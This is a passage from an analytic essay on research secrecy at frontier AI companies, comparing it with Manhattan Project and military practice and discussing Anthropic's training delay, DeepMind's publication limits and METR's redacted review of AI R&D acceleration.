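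Aschenbrenner expects the government to demand a security crackdown eventually. His best argument is that imposing extreme security all at once would be more painful and slow research much more than building it up step by step. RAND describes long preparation for its higher security levels, which supports him.

In June 2024 he predicted that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the American lead is much shorter than the years-long lead he expected if the secrets were safe. Leaks would explain this, but so would distillation, earlier published research, and Chinese engineers who were better than he thought. Only someone who knew what China had stolen could choose between these explanations.

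### What secrecy costs beyond the company

The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's publication limits would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Startups benefit from free research, so one would expect them to object. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* similarly argues that private research has slowed the exchange of ideas that once helped the field grow, but neither article gives a figure for the effect.

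Evidence from patent secrecy orders suggests the loss could be large, although Gross found no loss among wartime contractors, who could ask to share their secrets. If almost all frontier progress now happens inside a few companies, outsiders have less to contribute than they did in most fields of invention. But this is partly because of the secrecy, since university researchers can't improve a method they have never seen. They also lack computing power, which would hold them back even if they could read everything.

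A clearer loss comes from American companies hiding methods from each other. In 1940 American physicists kept their fission papers out of journals but went on sending the results to colleagues in the United States. DeepMind's six-month publication delay applies to readers in San Francisco as well as Beijing. Since the American companies are only a few months apart in their progress, some of them are almost certainly using time and computing power to rediscover what another already knows.

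Each company keeps its research secret because its closest competitors are American. When Google published the transformer, OpenAI used it to overtake Google, which was bad for Google but gave the United States another leading AI company. So the companies have too much reason to keep secrets from one another. As Aschenbrenner says, they also don't have enough reason to protect those secrets from foreign spies. Locking down each company would help with spying but could make the companies share even less with one another.

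### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the essay as a sequel to one from September that had called for slower AI development.

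Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Both could be right, because they measure different things. Customers and competitors will notice if the next model arrives six weeks late. But Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and what its researchers learn will go into the model when training starts. The forecasters want much longer delays, so they had some reason to emphasize how little effect this one would have.

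Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland expects that if companies followed this rule throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

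These estimates are relevant to secrecy, although Anthropic was not restricting what its staff could know. A pause in one step causes little delay if everyone can work on something else, whereas compartments slow people's work every day for as long as they last. A 10 percent slowdown over a year would lose a company more than five weeks of progress, far more than the two or three days that the forecasters attribute to the pause. A company worried about losing its lead should therefore prefer a short stop to secure its servers over permanent compartments, at least where the stop would protect it equally well. Such a stop would protect model weights much better than research insights.

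Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay changed what Anthropic would have done anyway, because AI companies keep such plans secret. One reader on LessWrong, the forum where StanislavKrym posted the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was now using its computers to refine them, as it would have done without a pause. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

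### What Anthropic removed from an outside review

Anthropic's secrecy also limited what the public could learn from an outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

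Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The review quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This worry is reasonable, since a description of how a company sped up its research could help a rival as much as a new algorithm.

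METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. It published its main conclusions about risk freely, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Government auditors reviewing the Excalibur laser had been able to tell their readers much less.

But METR wrote that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it meant. A few more informed readers would help most in such a case. The size of the speed-up also matters to governments, because a speed-up of 1.3 would mean gradual change, while one of 3 could leave them little time to respond.

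Even a reviewer with limited freedom to publish can correct a company. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. Livermore's critics of Excalibur could not have published a disagreement like that. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. That would let evaluators see more, but it would not by itself determine how much they could tell the public.

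### Where the military record applies

The military experience applies best inside the companies. Managers who draw up access lists at OpenAI, like security officers at Oak Ridge, must judge in advance what information other people will need for their work. The complaint that an employee had "everything or nothing" suggests that OpenAI's first attempt at restricting access was too crude. Los Alamos avoided much of this trouble by isolating the whole laboratory and letting its scientists talk to each other. An AI company could similarly allow fairly free discussion inside a secure building, but one spy there would then learn a great deal, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

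As with the bomb, a stolen training method is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Britain still needed years of work to build a bomb despite what it already knew. China has large AI companies and many skilled engineers, so, like the Soviet bomb program, it would be able to use much of what it stole.

AI companies have less power than the Manhattan Project did to stop people from taking secrets elsewhere. A scientist who left Los Alamos could not openly take a job in Moscow, and could go to prison for telling someone unauthorized about the bomb. AI researchers often change employers and take most of what they know with them. Companies can use contracts and trade-secret law, but these work much better against copying files than against using remembered knowledge.

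AI companies also have to sell what they build because, like IBM with its computers, they need the revenue to pay for the next generation. Competitors learn from each release what is possible, and they can query the model themselves. A company can avoid this by keeping its best models inside, but only for as long as sales of weaker ones pay for them.

AI secrets also probably lose their value sooner than military ones. The Defense Science Board's task force guessed in 1970 that military secrets lasted one to five years, while the gap between an American AI company and its closest rival is a few months. A delay that ends automatically, such as DeepMind's six months, therefore makes more sense for most AI methods than long secrecy. An exception would be a technique that makes it easy for an amateur to build a biological weapon, because the aim would be to keep it from everyone, not to protect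 a lead.

AI systems could reduce how much secrecy slows research, which no earlier technology did. An AI agent working on a secret project doesn't change employers or socialize with outsiders, and its operators can erase what it has learned when the task is done. If AI does most of the research, a company could withhold information from many of its human staff with less harm to its work than the Manhattan Project suffered when it did the same to its computing group. But an assistant that can search the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another, a danger that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention. That access could also be useful if the assistant could tell an engineer that another team had already solved a problem without revealing the rest of that team's work.

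In the military record, lost speed counts only as a loss, but some people in AI want progress to slow. Amodei wants the whole field to slow down at what he considers its most dangerous stage, and the AI Futures Project wants it to slow down much more. They might accept or even welcome a lockdown that slowed American companies by 10 percent if it also kept those companies' methods from others less willing to slow down. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. On this view, the size of the lead matters more than the leader's speed, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1945, and secrecy justifies a greater loss of speed than it would for a company that only wants better products.
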